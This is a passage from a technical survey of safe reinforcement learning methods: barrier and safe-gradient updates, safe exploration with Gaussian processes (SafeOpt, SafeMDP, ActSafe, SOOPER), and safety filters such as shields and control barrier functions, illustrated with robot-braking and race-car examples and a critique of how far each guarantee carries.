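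In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid-world experiment, two older methods also stayed safe throughout training. One was IPO, the log-barrier method with a fixed step size that had trouble finding feasible policies in the navigation tests above. But both older methods needed their step sizes tuned by hand, while LB-SGD calculated its own. This makes LB-SGD more practical for real robots, where tuning a step size means trying values that may turn out to be unsafe.

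### Safe gradient flow

A barrier is not the only way to limit how much of the margin an update can use. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that returns a safe policy whenever training happens to stop. With one limit, a margin $m$, and gradients $g$ of the reward and $b$ of the cost, it chooses the change $x$ in the parameters that solves

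$$\max_x\; g^\top x - \frac{\|x\|^2}{2h} \quad\text{subject to}\quad b^\top x + \frac{\|x\|^2}{2h} \le \alpha h\, m.$$

The left side of the constraint is the predicted rise in cost plus an allowance for curvature. CPO's linear constraint has no such allowance. If $h$ is small enough for the allowance to cover the true curvature, an update uses at most a fraction $\alpha h < 1$ of the margin. Because there is no barrier term, the policy can approach the limit, and the method does not give up reward to stay away from it. The method converges to the neighbourhood of a point that meets the standard conditions for a local optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

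With estimated gradients, the next policy is safe with probability at least $1-2\delta$, provided the batch of episodes is large enough. The required size grows as the margin and the step shrink. The guarantee covers a single update, so keeping the total failure probability over 1,000 updates to 5% requires $\delta = 0.000025$. This takes only about three times as many episodes per update as allowing a 5% risk in a single update. The learner can check whether a batch was large enough only after collecting it, and has to add episodes if it was not. Each further check adds a chance of error that the stated probability does not include.

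*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) extends the method to several limits and to data from earlier policies. The new version can also bring a slightly unsafe policy back within the limits with high probability, whereas a log barrier is undefined when any margin is negative.

### Margins from human judgements

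All of these methods use a numerical reward and cost from each episode, which aren't available when people judge a language model's answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the log barrier to this setting. The policy has to become more helpful while its average harmlessness stays above a threshold, and the margin is how far above the threshold that average is.

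Chen and colleagues assume that a judge who is asked whether an answer is harmless enough says yes with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the answer's distance above the threshold. (Their proof also allows other curves of this kind.) The algorithm can then work backwards. If a share $p$ of the judges say yes, it estimates $x$ as $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so 50% approval means that the answer is exactly at the threshold and 73% that it is about 1 above. Each update has four steps:

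1. The current policy answers a batch of prompts, and several judges say whether each answer is harmless enough. The algorithm averages the estimated distances and subtracts a confidence width, which gives a lower confidence bound on the margin.
2. For some of the prompts, the algorithm shifts the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction, a new one each time, and generates a second answer. Judges say which of the two answers is more helpful and which is more harmless.
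3. The algorithm estimates the gradients of helpfulness and harmlessness from the directions that did well in these comparisons. It then computes the barrier gradient with the lower confidence bound in place of the margin, which strengthens the push away from the limit.
4. It takes a step that uses at most half of the lower confidence bound on any margin.

Both policies answer each prompt using the same random numbers, so their answers are identical until the first word where the policies choose differently. This removes much of the noise from the comparison.

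The shifted policies in the second step are used only to gather data, but people still read their answers. Ni and Kamgarpour's guarantee does not cover these policies. Chen and colleagues cover them by making each shift small enough to use at most half of the smallest margin the proof guarantees. Under their assumptions, with high probability, every policy that produces an answer during training is within the limits.

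### Two experiments

Chen and colleagues compared their method with a primal-dual method for the same kind of feedback. Their first test was a small artificial decision process with six states, three actions and three constraints that conflict with the reward. Both methods started from a policy that chooses at random and satisfies all three constraints. The table shows the results of ten runs of 2,000 updates each, with 64 simulated judges per question in the low-noise setting and 8 in the high-noise one:

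| Method | Noise | Infeasible policies | Worst margin, including shifted policies | Final shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | low | 0% | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| Barrier | high | 0% | +0.048 | 0.93 |
| Primal-dual | low | 66.6% | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual | high | 68.9% | −0.242 | 0.18 |

The starting policy was 1.44 short of the best feasible return. The barrier method closed about 60% of that gap with low noise and 35% with high noise, when wider confidence bounds kept it further from the limits. The primal-dual method closed around 90%, partly by using infeasible policies. Its policies oscillated around the limits, as tends to happen with the multiplier updates described earlier. Other step sizes made between 33% and 83% of its policies infeasible, and no setting that Chen and colleagues tried brought that share close to zero.

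The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. Chen and colleagues froze the model and trained an adapter with only eight parameters, in three runs of 300 updates. The estimated margin was negative for 43.5% of the primal-dual method's policies and for none of the barrier method's. Average helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with the barrier method and to 2.94 with the primal-dual method. The primal-dual method's feasible policies averaged 2.86, so most of its advantage did not come from breaking the limit. Training for helpfulness alone reached 3.52, with a margin of about −0.9.

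The barrier method's smallest estimated margin was 0.025, and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.05, so judging by that estimate alone, the policy could have been slightly unsafe. But the margin settled near 0.17, and with 900 estimates that noisy, one as low as 0.025 is to be expected. The evidence on the shifted policies is weaker. Chen and colleagues report that none was infeasible, but each answered only one prompt, so they could measure only the average margin of all the shifted policies in an update.

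### How far the results carry

The experiments did not use the settings from the proof. In the artificial problem, the proof's formula gives a smoothness constant of about 111. Chen and colleagues used 0.5, which is five times the largest curvature they measured during the runs. A designer who needs safety from the first update cannot take that measurement beforehand. The proof would also require more than $10^{39}$ episodes per update, even with the most favourable value of $\ell$, while the experiment used at most 3,072. The results show that small, cautious steps worked on two problems, but they don't test the guarantee.

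Human judgements are the main expense. To come within about $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the proof needs on the order of

$$\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$$

judgements, where $d$ is the number of trainable parameters. Chen and colleagues point out that the leading term does not depend on $d$. But the other term is larger unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^5$, which is about 0.00003 even for eight parameters. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies that term by 32, and ordinary adapters have millions of parameters.

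The language-model experiment used about 157 million judgements per run. At ten seconds each, people would need more than 200 working years to make them. Chen and colleagues instead simulated the judges with two existing models that score answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

These simulated judges follow the assumed curve exactly and make independent errors, so asking more of them always improves the estimate. Human judges may all make the same error, which asking more of them would not correct. If 55% of judges, instead of 50%, approved of answers exactly at the threshold, the algorithm would overestimate the margin by 0.20, more than the 0.17 at which the barrier method settled. The policy could then be over the limit while the confidence bound still showed it to be safe. The experiment could not have revealed such an error, because it used the same scores to produce the judgements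 and to evaluate the policies.

The small adapter also made the task easier, because the method only had to learn how to balance two known directions in the model's internal activity. This is a much smaller problem than finding out which changes make a model safe. Chen and colleagues found these directions before training by comparing safe with unsafe answers, and more helpful with less helpful ones. The adapter's eight parameters control how far it pushes the model along them, and the researchers obtained the safe starting policy by setting the adapter to push towards safety. When they instead derived the directions from the model's weights alone, changing the parameters altered almost every answer but hardly affected average helpfulness or harmlessness.

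## Exploring with a learned model and its error bounds

Barrier methods take small steps and measure the margin again after each one. A learner can often look further ahead by assuming smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar results. Measuring one action then gives a bound on how bad similar actions can be, so the learner can certify some of them as safe before trying them.

### SafeOpt

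Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.0 m/s and the owner wants it to go faster. The robot brakes when it detects a pallet 80 cm ahead, and it must stop at least 10 cm short of it. Nobody knows the clearance $f(v)$ left after braking from other speeds $v$, but the robot gets a noisy measurement of it each time it brakes.

A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function like this one with an error band. It treats the clearances at all speeds as jointly normally distributed, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the clearances at any two speeds are correlated. Suppose the clearance has a standard deviation of 30 cm before any data, and the correlation fades over about 0.5 m/s. With a common kernel, one exact measurement at 1.0 m/s reduces the standard deviation to 6 cm at 1.1 m/s and 24 cm at 1.5 m/s, but leaves it at almost 30 cm at 2.0 m/s.

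Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, built an algorithm called SafeOpt on such predictions. It uses the band $\mu(v)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(v)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation and $\beta$ sets the width. Let $\ell(v)$ be the lower end of the band. The designer supplies a "seed", which is at least one option known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant $L$, the fastest rate at which $f$ can change. SafeOpt then adds a speed $v'$ to the safe set if some speed $v$ already in the set satisfies

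$$\ell(v) - L\,|v-v'| \ge h,$$

where $h$ is the required clearance of 10 cm.

Suppose the true clearance is $80-25v^2$ cm, which the robot doesn't know, and the owner sets $L$ to 100 cm per m/s, which is correct for speeds up to 2 m/s. The robot tests the fastest certified speed until the lower bound is 2 cm below the true clearance, then moves on in units of 0.01 m/s:

| Speed tested (m/s) | True clearance (cm) | Lower bound (cm) | Fastest certified speed afterwards (m/s) |
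|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 1.43 |
| 1.43 | 28.9 | 26.9 | 1.59 |
| 1.59 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 1.63 |
| 1.63 | 13.6 | 11.6 | 1.64 |
| 1.64 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 1.64 |

Exploration ends at 1.64 m/s, close to the true limit of 1.67 m/s. With $L=200$, it would take eight expansions instead of four and end at 1.63 m/s. With $L=50$, the first round of tests would certify 1.86 m/s, a speed at which the robot needs 86 cm to stop and hits the pallet.

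SafeOpt has to divide its tests between finding the best certified option and certifying new ones. It lists the options that could still be the best and those where a good result would enlarge the safe set, then tests the most uncertain option on either list. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, a simpler algorithm that tested only promising options sometimes got stuck, because it ignored mediocre options at the edge of the safe set that led to better ones. According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), SafeOpt instead explores too broadly, expanding the safe set in all directions, even those already known to be suboptimal.

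Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every option SafeOpt tests is safe and it eventually finds one within $\varepsilon$ of the best it can reach from the seed. The proof needs a very wide band:

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta).$$

Here $B$ bounds the squared norm of $f$, a measure of how large and how wiggly the function is, and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ tests can reveal about it. With $t=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma_t$ only 1, the band extends about 363 standard deviations on either side of the mean. To bring the lower bound within 2 cm of the mean, the robot's estimate of the clearance would have to be accurate to about 0.05 mm. Later proofs give much narrower bands. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for a similar band that gives about five standard deviations with the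 same $\gamma_t$ and a norm of 2.

### Making sure there is a way back

In SafeOpt, one test does not affect the next. A robot, however, can drive into a dead end, where every state it has visited may be safe but every way out is unsafe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore lets the agent enter a new state only if the error band certifies the state as safe, the agent can reach it from the current safe set, and a path of certified states leads back. The method assumes the agent knows where each action leads, but not which states are safe.

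The SafeMDP algorithm was tested on elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm used a limit of 25 degrees to leave a margin. The area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck. Another version checked for a way back but ignored the slopes, and it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.

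These results do not test the proof, because Turchetta and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 throughout. Their formula then gives a band of 1.4 standard deviations, and a normally distributed value falls below such a band about 8% of the time. They also had to tune the kernel to make the rover both safe and effective. On a real mission, operators could not choose a kernel by testing several to see which kept the rover out of the crater.

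If the agent doesn't know where its actions lead, it cannot plan a path back. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) solve this in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* with a Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory. The function $v(x)$ is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If a policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state with $v(x)\le c$, a system that starts in this set of states never leaves it and eventually settles at the target. Control engineers call the set a region of attraction.

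The learner doesn't know the next state exactly, so it computes an upper bound $u(x)$ on the value of $v$ after one step. It can only check a finite grid of states, and it requires

$$u(x) < v(x) - L'\tau$$

at every grid point in the region. The distance from any state to the nearest grid point is at most $\tau$, and the constant $L'$ covers what could happen between the points. Suppose $v=4$ at some grid point, the model predicts 3.2 after the next step with an error of at most 0.5, and the grid allowance is 0.2. The bound of 3.7 is below 3.8, so the point passes. With an error of 0.7 it would fail, and the certified region would have to end before it. More data shrink the error, which lets the region grow. The agent may try unfamiliar actions inside the region if the bound shows that they cannot take it outside, and it goes back to the certified policy at the boundary.

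Berkenkamp and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points the certified region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. As in the Mars experiment, they used a narrower band than the one in the proof. The main obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 values per variable, it has 10,000 points for a pendulum and $10^{24}$ for a drone with twelve variables.

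### From safe states to safe policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) avoids the grid by certifying whole policies. It learns a model of the dynamics with an error band and counts a policy as safe if its expected cost stays within the limit in every model inside the band. This extends the pessimism about cost in OptPess-LP and DOPE from finite environments to continuous positions and speeds.

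ActSafe learns in two stages. In the first, it runs the safe policies that visit the parts of the model with the most uncertainty, regardless of reward, because reducing that uncertainty lets it certify more policies as safe. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximizing reward. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit and the final policy is close to the best that can be reached with a given number of expansions of the certified set. Ignoring other factors, the number of episodes required in the first stage grows with the sixth power of the episode length $T$, so doubling $T$ multiplies that number by 64.

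With Gaussian processes on two small tasks, ActSafe behaved safely throughout ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the model's average prediction did not. For robots that learn from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks and allowed a warm-up of 200,000 steps, the length of 200 Safety Gym episodes, in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. They describe the warm-up as supervised and claim safety only after it.

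### SOOPER

Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a "prior policy" that stays within the cost limit throughout the initial error band, like the simulator-trained policy in the first section. SOOPER lets a less conservative policy choose actions as long as the prior policy could still take over and finish within the cost limit.

After each episode, the algorithm updates its model, which predicts the next state with an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. The set of plausible dynamics contains every function within a multiple $\beta_n$ of this uncertainty. Finding the worst function in the set is too hard, so SOOPER uses the average prediction and adds a penalty for uncertainty to each step's cost:

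$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big)\Big].$$

The sum runs over a trajectory that starts with action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the prior policy from then on. With a large enough $\lambda$, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the true expected cost.

At each step the new policy proposes an action $a_t$, and the algorithm checks whether

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{spent so far}} \;+\; \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) \;<\; d.$$

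Ignoring discounting, the agent takes an action if $Q_n$ plus the amount already spent is within the budget. Otherwise the prior policy chooses. With a budget of 10 and 6 already spent, the agent may take an action with $Q_n=3$ but not one with $Q_n=5$. If better data later reduce the second estimate to 3.5, the agent may take that action too.

**Safety theorem.** If the model's error band is valid and the other assumptions hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected cost is at most $d$ in every episode. This bound applies to the policy the agent runs, including the steps where the prior takes over.

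The new policy does its risky learning inside the model. A simulated episode ends when the check fails, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that state. If the estimate is 0.50 and the agent can find a permitted route worth 0.62, it learns to take that route and avoid the hand-over. Otherwise, it loses nothing by handing over. This removes the cost limit from the planning problem, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, so it doesn't need a separate exploration stage like ActSafe's.

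**Regret theorem.** Under the same assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policies $\bar\pi_n$ that the agent runs stay within the limit and satisfy

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J(\pi^*)-J(\bar\pi_n)\big) \;\le\; O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big),$$

where $\Gamma$, like $\gamma_t$ in SafeOpt, measures how much the data can reveal. Wendl and colleagues conclude that the average loss shrinks to zero, which is true only if $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough. With the kernel from the Mars experiment, the best general bounds on $\Gamma$ make the right-hand side grow faster than $N$ even for a function of one variable, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the smoother kernel from the braking example and five variables, it contains the 21st power of a logarithm. Leaving out constants, the bound on average loss then falls below 1 after about $10^{99}$ episodes.

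### Simulated tasks and a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies on deliberately wrong dynamics for five simulated tasks, then continued learning on the true dynamics. SOOPER's highest recorded cost stayed within the limit on all five, and its reward at least matched that of every competitor that also stayed within the limit. The competitors included SAILR, which also hands control to a backup policy, and a primal-dual method. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when it started from two million logged steps of a Safety Gym task, and in a pole-balancing task that used only camera images.

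The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the steering and motion-capture system made the car hard to control. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. In five runs with different random seeds, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout learning.

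This is better evidence than most methods in this field have, because the car actually learned on the track. But five runs provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if each run had a 45% chance of breaking the limit, all five would stay within it about 5% of the time. The published curves also average the five runs, which could hide a brief violation in one of them.

### What the error bounds depend on

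All these guarantees depend on the error band containing the true values, even where the agent has no data. The designer has to supply the facts that ensure this.

SOOPER's theory assumes that the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, reward and cost are known. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) warns that accurate estimates may be difficult to get in real applications, and that errors can distort the safe region. Some variants of SafeOpt therefore drop the constant and certify any option whose own lower bound is above the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used this approach to tune the controllers of small drones, and *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes such variants as popular. The designer has one fewer number to specify, but safety then depends entirely on the kernel and the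 width of the confidence band. No choice of either helps if the system's behaviour changes abruptly. For example, a robot's braking distance may double from one metre to the next when it reaches a wet patch of floor, and tests on dry floor give no warning of this.

The width of the error band depends on a bound $B$ on the norm of the unknown function. Measurements cannot establish this bound, because a function can fit all of them and still change wildly in between. The choice of $B$ greatly affects how many models must be sampled in SBSRL, an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues. SBSRL draws random models from a Gaussian process and requires a policy to stay within a slightly tightened limit in all of them. Its proof needs enough draws for at least one to be close to the true function. With four state variables and a 5% chance of failure, that takes at least 8,900 models for $B=2$ and about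 200 million for $B=3$. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

**Calibrated uncertainty.** The race car's model was an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same task, and the spread of their predictions served as the uncertainty estimate. Networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Wendl and colleagues found the spread reliable in their experiments, and they mention methods that rescale it to match observed errors. Rescaling can correct the spread where the agent has data, but the proof also requires the spread to be right for actions the agent has never tried.

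There is good evidence that an agent needs to make some allowance for uncertainty in its model. In two simulated tasks, Vignola and colleagues applied the cost limit only to the model's average prediction, and the agent broke the limit in both. When they applied it to every sampled model, the agent stayed within the limit. They saw the same pattern in three runs on a race car, where using the ensemble's average led to higher collision costs.

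The size of the allowance is another matter. The safety theorem for SOOPER sets

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{k})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $k$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\bar C$ is at least the largest cost of a step. Take $\bar C = 1$, $k=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a modest $\beta$ of 2. To keep the total penalty on the prior policy's cost below 1, the model's uncertainty must be 39,600 times smaller than the noise, which takes about 1.6 billion measurements around each state the prior policy visits. With less data, a prior policy with a margin of 1 would itself fail the check, and the agent would never do anything else. The race car improved far sooner than that, so its success supports the hand-over rule but doesn't test the theorem.

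The prior policy must be safe from the usual starting states. Wendl and colleagues also assume that its expected future cost is no higher than the best policy's in every state, because a new policy may take the car to places the prior would never have gone, and the prior must be able to bring it back to safety from there.

**Resets.** SOOPER and SBSRL learn in episodes and need the system reset to a starting state after each one. Learning without resets is an open problem for both methods, according to their papers. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) avoid resets by requiring every plan to end in a known safe set under all plausible dynamics. The agent must always be able to return to that set, but it seldom has to because it keeps replanning as it moves. In exchange, they assume that the noise has a known maximum size.

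### Safe policies the agent cannot reach

Suppose a pillar stands in the middle of an aisle. The robot's baseline passes it on the left, but passing on the right would be faster and just as safe. SafeOpt can certify paths progressively closer to the pillar until they reach the minimum clearance. Every path between there and the right-hand side hits the pillar, so SafeOpt stops expanding before it reaches the faster route.

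More data from the left would not help. Two warehouses could be identical except for a rack blocking the right-hand side of one. Every measurement the robot can safely make is the same in both, so an algorithm that must be safe in both can never try the right-hand side of either. Assuming smoothness doesn't help either, because the right-hand side is too far from the data for the error band to exclude a rack.

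Prajapat and colleagues draw the general conclusion that an agent cannot discover disconnected safe policies without running possibly unsafe ones. They promise good performance only relative to policies connected to those the agent can already certify. Vignola and colleagues state the condition as path-connectedness. A policy $\pi$ counts as reachable if there is a continuous path of policies $\rho(z)$, for $z$ from 0 to 1, with $\rho(0)=\pi$ and $\rho(1)$ among the initial safe policies, such that every policy on the path satisfies

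$$J_c(\rho(z)) \le d-\xi.$$

The optimality theorem compares the final policy only with reachable ones. The margin $\xi$ covers the remaining errors in the model, and a smaller $\xi$ can connect groups of safe policies that were separate. If the only route between two groups leads through policies with a margin of 0.05, an agent that needs a margin of 0.1 cannot use it unless a more accurate model lowers the required margin to 0.05.

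The regret theorem for SOOPER has no such condition, although it compares the agent with the best policy overall. This is probably because it assumes that the prior policy has some chance of taking every available action and that noise can push the system into any state. The agent then eventually collects data from everywhere, but this may take far too long to be practical. For example, if the prior policy's steering angle is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, it will steer at least 20 degrees to the right of its average about once in $10^{23}$ steps.

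Randomizing over whole routes would be quicker. Under a limit on expected cost, the robot could pass the pillar on the right once in 125 trips, just as it tried the shortcut between the racks. Vignola and colleagues rule this out because they consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state. The constraint of Prajapat and colleagues must hold at every step, so even one such trial would be too risky. The owner would have to supply a second starting policy, already known to be safe, that passes on the right.

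## Blocking unsafe actions before they are taken

SOOPER hands control to a prior policy when a proposed action could break the cost budget. A safety filter, or shield, is a separate component between the learner and the environment that makes this kind of check. At each step the learner proposes an action, and the filter checks whether the robot could still stay safe afterwards. If not, the filter replaces the action with one that passes the check. The filter doesn't depend on how the learner works, so even a learner that acts at random stays safe. The check has to cover more than the next state, as with the robot rolling towards a rack in the first section.

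### Solving a game in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the check as a game between the agent and its environment. The designer writes the safety rules in a formal language and supplies an abstraction, a simplified model with finitely many states that covers everything the environment might do. The abstraction needs no rewards or probabilities.

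Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The learner tries to save energy within these rules. An algorithm finds the safe states by working backwards:

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule as lost.
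2. Mark a state as lost if every available action could lead to a lost state.
3. Repeat the second step until it finds no more lost states.

In every remaining state, at least one action leads to another remaining state whatever the environment does. The shield permits exactly the actions that do this. For the tank, the game has 602 states. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could drain before the valve may open again.

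The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and correct unsafe choices. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, within the limits of the abstraction, the shield enforces the rules and never blocks an action unnecessarily. In a driving simulation, the shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded learner, which was still hitting walls at the end of training.

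### Braking before a wall

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so engineers often use a control barrier function instead of a game. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this approach for problems such as adaptive cruise control. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is negative in every unsafe state, and the filter permits only actions that satisfy

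$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. It therefore stays above $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$ and never becomes negative.

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards a wall at speed $v$, at a distance $d$. The learner chooses the acceleration $u$, and the brakes can slow the robot by at most $b = 2$ m/s². The distance alone would not work as a barrier function, because it changes at the rate $-v$ whatever acceleration the robot chooses now. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) explains that a function the action doesn't affect directly is not a valid barrier. Subtracting the stopping distance solves the problem:

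$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{v}{b}\,u.$$

While the robot is moving, the barrier condition then becomes

$$u \le b\Big(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\Big).$$

The table shows what happens at 2 m/s, with $\alpha = 1$ per second, if the learner always proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². At this speed the robot needs 1 m to stop.

| Distance to wall (m) | $h$ (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Acceleration after filtering (m/s²) |
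|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

In general, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the proposal $u_{\text{prop}}$:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

This is a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. If $\dot h$ depends linearly on the action, the constraint has the form $p^\top u \ge q$, where $p$ and $q$ depend on the current state. With a single constraint and no other limits on the action, an unsafe proposal becomes

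$$u = u_{\text{prop}} + \frac{q - p^\top u_{\text{prop}}}{\|p\|^2}\,p.$$

### What the guarantee requires

A correct filter keeps the robot safe at every step from the first trial onwards, whatever action the learner proposes. This holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, the filter has a correct model of everything that affects safety, and there is always at least one permitted action.

In the braking example, the robot can always keep $h$ constant by braking fully. Other barriers can require harder braking than the robot can manage. Suppose the designer instead requires that the robot's speed in metres per second never exceed its distance from the wall in metres. At 3 m/s and 3 m from the wall, the robot would have to slow down at 3 m/s² to comply, but its brakes provide only 2 m/s². The quadratic program then has no solution, although the robot could still stop in 2.25 m. *Feasibility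 and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) develops tests that designers can use to identify in advance where such conflicts can occur.

An incorrect model is more dangerous because the filter may give no warning. According to the barrier function, a robot moving at 2 m/s can still stop when it is 1 m from the wall, but on a wet floor where the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², it would hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The designer could assume the weaker braking everywhere, but the robot would then have to brake fully from 2 m away even on a dry floor. Shields computed by solving a game have the same weakness. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the game counts as won once the environment does something the abstraction rules out, so the shield guarantees nothing after that point. They consider some model unavoidable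 because the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

### Allowing a small risk

If somebody could step out from between the racks too close for the robot to stop, a shield that rules out all risk blocks the shortcut however rarely this happens. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. For each action $a$ they compute $p(a)$, the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. The shield permits $a$ if

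$$\delta\,p(a) \le \min_{a'} p(a'),$$

where $\delta$ is a strictness setting between 0 and 1, not a failure probability. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may carry up to twice the lowest available risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a choice.

Jansen and colleagues tested a shield on a simulated forklift that shared a warehouse with other vehicles. Using the shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of training episodes that ended successfully from 16% to 71%. But the shield looked only ten steps ahead and relied on a learned model of the other vehicles' behaviour.

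Like the earlier shield for logged data, this one lets permitted risks add up, even with a perfect model. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give a three-step example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. In each of the first two steps, the agent can take an optional 10% risk, and in the third a 10% risk is unavoidable. With $\delta = 0.5$, the shield permits both optional risks, and taking them brings the total risk to 27.1%. To enforce a limit of 20%, a shield must allow the second optional risk only if the agent declined the first, so it has to track the agent's earlier actions.

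Giving the shield memory is not enough either. Suppose chance sends the robot into the left or right aisle with equal probability, each aisle has a safe route and one that always ends in a collision, and the limit on the probability of collision is 50%. A policy that takes the bad route in only one aisle meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot is in the left aisle, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one, so it must either block some policies that meet the limit or let through one that doesn't. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can enforce the limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged. The classical shield does both when the limit is zero.

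A shield can still enforce a limit if it rules out some safe policies. Heck and colleagues build one that at first allows only the safest actions. It blocks a riskier action when the agent first proposes it, then allows it from the next episode on if the riskiest policy it would then allow stays within the limit. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent must instead divide its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states before it knows which one will occur. In the example with two aisles, the agent could assign the whole allowance to the left aisle and none to the right.

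These methods need the true transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield can remain valid when the designer knows only a range for each probability. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns such ranges from data. However, its shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so the agent may reach states where the guarantee no longer holds.

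### Does filtering hold learners back?

Critics of filtering say it distorts learning and makes agents timid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses one cause, action aliasing, in which the filter replaces different unsafe actions with the same safe one. When the robot in the braking example is 2 m from the wall, proposals of −0.5, 0 and 1 m/s² all become −1 m/s² and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no sign that −0.5 m/s² was closest to being safe. The effect is worse when the filter is part of the policy network, because the training signal in the blocked direction is then exactly zero.

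A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties often led to better results than fixed penalties or none. In a grid-world experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, however, agents penalized for corrected actions settled on a poor route. The only agent to find the best route received no penalty and submitted a ranked list of three actions at each step. Penalties can help an agent find safe actions, but they also change its objective and may keep it away from good routes close to danger.

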